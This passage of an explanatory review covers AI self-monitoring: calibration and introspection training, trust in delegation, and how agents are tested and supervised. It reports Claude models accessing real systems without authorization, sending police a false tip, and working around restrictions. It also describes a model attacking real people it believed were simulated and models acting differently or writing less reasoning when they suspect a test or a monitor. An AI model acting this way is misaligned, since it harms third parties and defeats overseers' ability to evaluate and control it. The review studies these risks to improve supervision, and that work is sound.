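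|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) fell almost to zero on HotpotQA but was still 0.21 on the other tasks. The AUROC hardly fell on those tasks, so the model could separate its right answers from its wrong ones about as well on new kinds of question as on familiar ones. It is more useful for this ability to transfer than for calibration to, because relabelling the confidence scores can fix only calibration.

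In a similar experiment, *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) tested a model trained on trivia with the Brier reward alone. On trivia, the AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.83 and the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.16. On school mathematics, the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.67, but the ECE stayed at about 0.33. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

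Two comparisons by Damani and colleagues help show whether the model learned to assess its answers or only to sound careful. When they told the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained for accurate confidence to skip this analysis, its ECE was only 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward rather than the written analysis.

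But the model's confidence is not fully coherent. If a question has only one right answer, a model's confidence in the different answers it gives across attempts should add up to no more than 100%. On new tasks, the total was often higher. The tests also covered monitoring much more than control. A vote that gave more weight to confident answers beat an ordinary vote, but an outside program did the weighting. To test control, researchers would have to give the trained model tools and see whether it fetched another log when its confidence was low.

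### Training a model to report its internal states

Introspection is harder to train because researchers need to know what is happening inside the model. Concept injection solves this problem because researchers choose what to change inside the model.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models to detect injections of 500 concepts. Training took just four passes through the data and changed only a small set of added weights. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. The best detector, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept correctly in 71.2% of cases. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the models reported an injection when there was none.

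New concepts are a fairly easy test because the researchers computed all the vectors in the same way, so they also tried ten other methods, keeping the vectors the same length. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. When a method's vectors had a cosine of at least about 0.8 with the training vectors, the model detected at least about 90% of the injections. At 0.70 it detected 64%, and below 0.3 it detected at most 9%.

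The model had learned to detect changes to its activations only in certain directions, partly because some training examples contained random vectors and taught it to answer that nothing had happened. A server agent trained this way might report one kind of tampering almost every time and miss another kind completely.

Detection didn't help the models resist the injections either. Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors that pushed five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions. The injections misled Gemma 2 9B 14.1% of the time before the training and 39.6% afterwards, and the other four models also became easier to mislead. One reason is that strong injections often made the original models write gibberish, while the trained ones fluently gave the wrong answer. Still, a model that used its detection to correct its answers should have done better, so the training taught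 the models to report injections without teaching them to resist.

The training also lowered Gemma's score on school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%. Even without an injection, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1% before.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* tested whether training on one task improved performance on another. Llama 3.2 1B was trained to find which of ten sentences contained an injection, and its average accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. On the untrained task of identifying which of two sentences had the stronger injection, its best average accuracy was 52.2%, up from 30.2%. The paper presents this as generalization, but guessing would score 50%. The original model tended to choose the weaker injection, so training seems mainly to have removed this tendency. At the most favourable layer and strength, however, accuracy rose from 49.9%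 to 100%, so some ability may have transferred, but only under some conditions.

In both studies, the model reports a disturbance from outside. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models to describe their ordinary processing. For example, a model had to say what kind of text makes a certain pattern appear in its activations, or how its answer would change if a hint were removed from the question. Existing interpretability tools supplied the right answers.

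Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own activations scored 76 out of 100 for patterns it had not seen in training, compared with 59 for copying the description of the most similar training pattern. The researchers also tested whole activations, a type of internal state that the training had not included. On this test, which used a different scale, Llama-3.1-8B scored about 50. Copying scored 39, a Qwen model of similar size scored 21, and a Llama model almost nine times as large scored at most 34.

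An earlier version of Llama, trained in the same way, explained Llama-3.1-8B's activations about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. This apparent privileged access therefore seems to come from using a similar internal code, not from being the same model. The set-up also differed from ordinary introspection. The original model stayed fixed and a trained copy received its activations as an input, so the copy was interpreting a closely related model's activations rather than reporting its own.

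### Learning the test instead of the ability

A model can also learn to answer questions about itself without examining itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to begin or continue its answers to 500 prompts with randomly chosen words. The model became better at predicting its first or second word when asked, although it was never trained to make these predictions. The paper attributes this to an association between the prompt and the word, so that asking "What will your first word be?" brings out the same word as the prompt does.

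Self-knowledge about longer-term habits is harder to train. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared what 12 models predicted about their behaviour with what they did, such as how often they abandoned a right answer when a user objected. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.24 with their behaviour. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their behaviour just as well, at 0.28, so the models seemed to be describing a typical AI assistant.

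The researchers then trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at the type of prediction they had practised, but the gains did not carry over broadly to other behaviours or question types. The training also changed the models' behaviour. For example, a model might learn from its record that it gives in to users 40% of the time, while the same training lowers the rate to 25%. Its answer of 40% would then be out of date. Another round of training could correct the figure but might change the behaviour again.

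Blandfort and Pawar suggest that some self-reports are easier to train than others because the computation that produces an answer contains information about that answer, which training can connect to a report. No single computation contains the rate at which a model gives in to users, so training can only add that rate as a memorized fact. If this explanation is right, "I am unsure of this diagnosis" would be a better training target for a server agent than "I misdiagnose a third of network faults", and the agent could look up its error rate in its records anyway.

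Better controls can rule out some of the shortcuts. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared two kinds of training on classification tasks. After models were trained on explanations built around their own predictions, their later explanations matched their behaviour better, by 0.09 to 0.29 points for the larger models. Training on the right answers to the same tasks often changed the match by less than 0.01 points, so practice at the task did not cause the improvement.

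*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett et al., 2025) reports a more demanding kind of transfer. Training improved models' reports of how much weight they gave to different factors in a decision. It also improved their reports about other complex decisions, including ones they had not been trained to make. This is good evidence that the models learned more than a detector for a single task, although the paper claims generalization only "to at least some degree".

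### Training or exploration?

Miehling and colleagues would prefer agents to start with less training and learn more by exploring. None of these training studies compares a lightly trained agent that explores with a heavily trained one, so they provide no direct evidence for this approach.

Most of the indirect evidence suggests that these abilities depend on strong initial training. Astorga and colleagues' method keeps only correct solutions, so a model that never solved a problem would have nothing to learn from. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that their training redirected a computation that the original model already performed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced the detection of injected thoughts to preference training, which is applied to a model already trained on an enormous amount of text.

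*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* reports the closest thing to a case of emergence. The researchers trained Qwen3 models to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had random weights for five qualities, such as price and noise. The models saw which choices were right but not the weights, and they were never trained to describe the weights. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't work them out from common sense.

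The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well long before it could explain its choices. At an early checkpoint, the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. After three times as much training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, so accurate reports had emerged during training.

The researchers think the reports improved because the model came to store the weights in earlier layers, where its existing machinery for describing things could use them. They tested this on a model with 14 billion parameters, which normally couldn't report its weights accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate. Choosing and reporting also shared more components in models whose reports were accurate.

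However, the model may have learned facts about Gregor Samsa rather than about itself. The question was what he would prefer, which the model could answer correctly without representing its own thinking. The result also gives little support to starting with a weak model. The smaller Qwen models learned to choose almost as well as the largest one, but ordinary training didn't make their reports accurate, and two of them reported weights that tended to be the opposite of those they used.

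One experiment by Astorga and colleagues comes closer to learning by exploration. Qwen2.5-7B improved about as much from worlds it had written itself as from worlds written by GPT-5. This resembles AlphaGo Zero's self-play, but Qwen had already been trained extensively on text and code, and a program checked whether its solutions were right.

A direct test would give two agents the same amount of computation. One would use most of it on reading and on solved causal problems, and the other on experiments in simulated server rooms. Both would then have to diagnose faults in new systems with random causes and say which of their diagnoses to trust. If the second agent did better, the researchers would still need to train a third on records of those experiments to find out whether the advantage came from choosing the experiments or only from seeing the results.

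## How should self-monitoring agents be tested and supervised?

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent, the planner, to make an online shop faster before Monday's sale. The planner finds that the database is slow and tells a database agent to make it smaller. The database agent finds that old orders take up most of the space, so it tells a third agent to delete every order more than two years old. The shop gets faster, but in April the accountants discover that the records they need for the tax office are gone.

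All three agents could have been 99% confident that their own step would work, and been right, but that confidence would not have shown whether anybody wanted the deletion. Miehling and colleagues list open problems with delegating work between agents in this way, including whom to trust with a job, how goals change as agents pass them on, and who decides when the request doesn't cover a situation.

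### Whether trust carries over

People usually delegate based on past performance, and they generalize from it. Someone who wrote good code on one project will probably write good code on the next. Miehling and colleagues point out that an agent that trusts others only on tasks they have already done will have too little data to delegate much. If it generalizes too freely, it will give jobs to agents that can't do them. Miehling and colleagues leave open how far an agent should generalize and how it should treat a completely new agent.

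A small calculation shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose the third agent has succeeded at 38 of 40 restarts and 1 of 2 deletions. The planner counts each restart as a fraction w of a deletion, and adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure so that an agent with no record starts at 50%. Its estimate of the agent's chance of success at the next deletion is

(2 + 38w) / (4 + 40w).

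This is 50% if restarts are ignored, 73% if w = 0.1, and 91% if a restart counts as much as a deletion. The right value of w depends on how well success at restarts predicts success at deletions, which somebody has to measure across many agents.

Good performance on one task may not justify trusting an agent with another, even when the tasks look similar. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, was excellent at answering Chen and colleagues' questions about named variables but almost never repaired a production system, so a planner that used those answers to choose a repair agent would choose badly.

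The same problem applies to an agent's conduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is plausible, but it is a judgment about how well behaviour on one task predicts behaviour on another.

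### How a goal changes on the way

Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in choosing means from autonomy in choosing goals. Each agent in the example chooses only the means to a goal it was given, but those means become the next agent's goal, so the system as a whole sets goals that no person gave it. The longer the chain, the less the original request constrains the last agent, and the third agent in the example may never have seen the words "before Monday's sale".

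Even a single handover can change an instruction, as it often did in Yang and Shi's customer service team. Sending the original request along with every subgoal, and having each agent compare the two, would catch some errors. It wouldn't have saved the orders, because the engineer's request didn't mention them.

A person or another agent could also check the subgoals. Miehling and colleagues doubt that people can check them all at the speed and scale companies want from agents, and using another agent as the monitor raises the same question of whether to trust it.

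A low error rate per completion, meaning per model output, can still affect many tasks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that working around restrictions and permission escalation involving subagents (agents started by another agent) each occurred in fewer than 0.01% of completions. But a long task can require thousands of completions. If a task took 1,000 completions and each had an independent 0.01% chance of such an event, about 10% of such tasks would contain at least one. The real share may be much lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit and the events probably cluster in a few tasks. However, monitoring counts only the events it detects, so the reported rates may be too low.

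### Who decides what the request leaves open

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts, which are always incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation. In 1986, Grossman and Hart developed the idea of residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract doesn't cover. For example, a shop's lease might set the rent and opening hours but not mention solar panels. If the landlord holds the residual rights over the roof, the tenant has to ask before installing any.

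The engineer's request is also an incomplete contract. Since nobody had assigned the residual rights, whichever agent reached the decision about old orders first made it. Miehling and colleagues suggest assigning these rights in advance. Agents would make routine decisions with clear measures of success and limited risk, decisions that need heavy computation or information only they have, and decisions that a person would be too slow to make. People would decide long-term strategy, new questions of value, and anything with serious or irreversible safety risks. If the designers also counted the loss of company records as such a risk, a person would decide whether to delete them, however confident the agents were.

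The categories overlap, though. If someone attacks the shop at 3 a.m., wiping an infected server is both urgent and irreversible. One solution is to let the agent take only the reversible step by itself, in this case disconnecting the server. Miehling and colleagues also warn that many small risks can add up. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

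Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder, and the model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam.

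Adding forms to the list would close this gap but leave others. Anthropic could instead have let the model read pages freely and made it ask permission before sending anything. This would have prevented the tip, but it would also have blocked harmless actions such as using a website's search box, and someone would have had to answer all the requests.

### When an agent should ask

Miehling and colleagues propose that an agent hand a decision to a person when it is unsure, early enough for the person to understand the situation. If the person always knows the right answer, the agent should ask whenever

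chance of being wrong × cost of being wrong > cost of asking.

Suppose a question takes ten minutes of an engineer's time and a wrong repair wastes five hours. The agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10/300, or about 3%. If a wrong repair wastes only 20 minutes, the agent should ask when that chance is above 50%.

An overconfident agent will ask too rarely under this rule. If its confidence also barely differs between its successes and its failures, as with the programming agents Kaddour and colleagues tested, it will ask about the wrong decisions too.

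An outside program can force an agent to ask for help, as in the *MIRROR* experiments. But those experiments didn't penalize the agent for handing over a question, so the results can't show whether the benefits of asking outweighed the drawbacks.

Asking for approval also takes up a person's attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a week, of which 10 are harmful. If it asks about 100 decisions, including 8 of the harmful ones, an engineer who reads each request carefully catches 90% of those 8, or about 7. If it asks about 500 decisions, including all 10 harmful ones, the engineer starts approving requests after a glance and catches only half of the harmful ones, or 5. These numbers are invented, but they show how asking more often can let more harm through. Metacognitive sensitivity matters too, because an agent that chose its 100 questions at random would include only one harmful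 decision on average.

A system can also alert people without relying on the agent's doubts, so it can work even when the agent is certain that it is doing the right thing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into types) that monitors models in test environments. If a model aggressively probes the environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

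### Noticing a restriction and stopping

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. In two of them, Claude worked around a restriction, where a self-monitoring agent might be expected to stop. It did so either to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or to get past limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

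These cases don't prove that Claude recognized the restrictions as limits it should respect. A server agent that gets an error message should often try another approach, and an error caused by a fault can look much like one caused by a prohibition. The cases also can't show how often noticing a restriction leads to stopping, because they include only actions that went wrong. To find out, researchers would have to count every time an agent met a restriction, including the times it stopped.

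More direct evidence comes from a security test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, ran in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access and ran without its usual security safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations.

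In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

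If the model never considered the harm until somebody asked, a scaffold could ask it before every risky action whether the action would harm someone, and block the action if the model says yes. But the model may also consider the harm and carry on. When Anthropic edited the record of one of its own four incidents to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. In some of the incidents, models tried to stop the task. Noticing a problem therefore sometimes leads a model to stop, but not reliably enough to replace an outside block.

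### When the agent suspects a test

A model that can represent its own situation may also recognize when it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it makes test results harder to interpret. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often detect tests.

Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined records of its behaviour in automated tests, and a judge scored each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced one of its choices. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's records reached this score,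 compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

In December, AISI published the results of its own tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it, so the 96% figure doesn't conflict with Anthropic's 43%.

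The effect on a test depends on how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. Let a be the share of cases in which the model suspects a test. The overall failure rate is

a × (failure rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (failure rate when it doesn't).

Suppose a model fails 0.5% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, researchers will measure a failure rate of about 0.9%. If it suspects one in only 5% of ordinary cases, its failure rate in use will be about 9.5%, more than ten times as high. But if the model fails equally often either way, its suspicion doesn't bias the measurement. cheema calls this evaluation invariance and criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because researchers can't judge how far to trust a result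 just from how often the model suspects a test.

Comparing cases with and without suspicion could give a confounded estimate of how suspicion affects behavior, because a strange scenario might both make a model suspicious and tempt it to misbehave. Researchers need an intervention, such as changing only how real the situation appears, as Anthropic did when it edited the record of the incident. In a related intervention, OpenAI told agents that a monitor was watching, and they wrote noticeably less of their reasoning, 凤凰网科技 reports.

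Suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour, either. Mythos 5 used the idea that people were simulated as a reason to attack them. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour in a test as important evidence of a problem, even if the model believed that nobody would get hurt. This seems right, because Mythos 5 attacked real people in the mistaken belief that they were simulated.

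It is also unclear how to interpret improvements in behavior. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or greater awareness of being tested.

### Which step caused the failure

Failure attribution is the search for the decisive error behind an agent's failure, usually defined as the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Finding that step requires counterfactual reasoning, which is hard because agents' records are long.

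*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses language models to identify a decisive error. A model first lists every step that looks faulty. It then draws a graph of which steps depended on which, connecting two steps only if it judges the earlier one both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It proposes a decisive error based on this graph.

The method then examines the steps connected to the proposed one. A model writes a corrected version of the whole record. To test step 12, for example, the method combines corrected steps 1 to 12 with the original steps from 13 onwards, and a model predicts the result. If this prediction is much closer to the right answer than the prediction with only steps 1 to 11 corrected, step 12 is probably decisive.

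One record came from three agents looking for a missing character in a short computer program. At step 8, a web-search agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language's symbols. At step 9, the coordinating agent passed them on without checking. At step 12, a third agent made up a solution based on them, and the system gave the wrong character. The method chose step 12 because correcting the earlier steps reduced the error but didn't remove it.

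Wang and colleagues tested the method on 184 records of failures in which people had marked the decisive error. The table shows how often each method found the exact step of that error, averaged over six language models.

| Method | Short records (8.7 steps on average) | Long records (51.6 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads the whole record once | 20.8% | 3.7% |
| ECHO, the best earlier method | 32.3% | 16.7% |
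| DCFA | 44.8% | 20.7% |

DCFA is clearly better than the earlier methods on short records. On long ones, it beats ECHO by 4 percentage points, or only about two of the 58 records. It still picks the wrong step in about four out of five long records, although a random guess would be right only about 2% of the time.

Even these scores may overstate how well the method would work in real use, because it is given the right answer to the original task, which an investigator often won't have. It also uses a language model to predict the effects of its interventions instead of carrying them out. A stronger test would restore the system to its state at step 12, correct that step and run the agents from there several times. This is often possible in a test environment, because the scaffold can save everything the agents read and wrote, but it is impossible for last night's server outage.

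The decisive error may not be the step that deserves the blame. In the online shop, a correction by any of the three agents would have saved the orders, so by the definition the decisive error is the planner's instruction to make the database smaller. Yet that instruction was reasonable, and most people would blame the agent that decided to delete the orders. If the planner used failure attribution to update its trust in the other agents, it would need to account for this difference and for the method's frequent mistakes.

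### A help and a complication

Self-monitoring could make supervision much easier. If an agent reports a doubt before the deletion, the engineer may be able to prevent it. Otherwise, an investigator in April has to search a long record for the cause. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Accurate reports of doubt would add to that evidence, but models' reports about their internal states are still unreliable.

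The opposing view is that an agent that can represent its own situation can also represent its tests and monitors, so an agent that is better at monitoring itself may be harder to monitor from outside. Agents can also do more of their thinking without writing it down. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

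Both views can be right, because a warning can be useful evidence of an error even if the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a step is correct. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 steps are wrong, and it flags 6 of these along with 5 of the correct steps. More than half of the flagged steps are wrong, so they are worth checking. Of the 89 steps without a flag, 4 are also wrong, which is about 4%. That may be acceptable for a restart, but it is far too high for deleting a company's records. The rate could also be higher in ordinary use than in tests if the agent flags fewer of its errors when it doesn't suspect a test. The engineer should therefore have to approve the deletion even if none of the three agents reports doubt.
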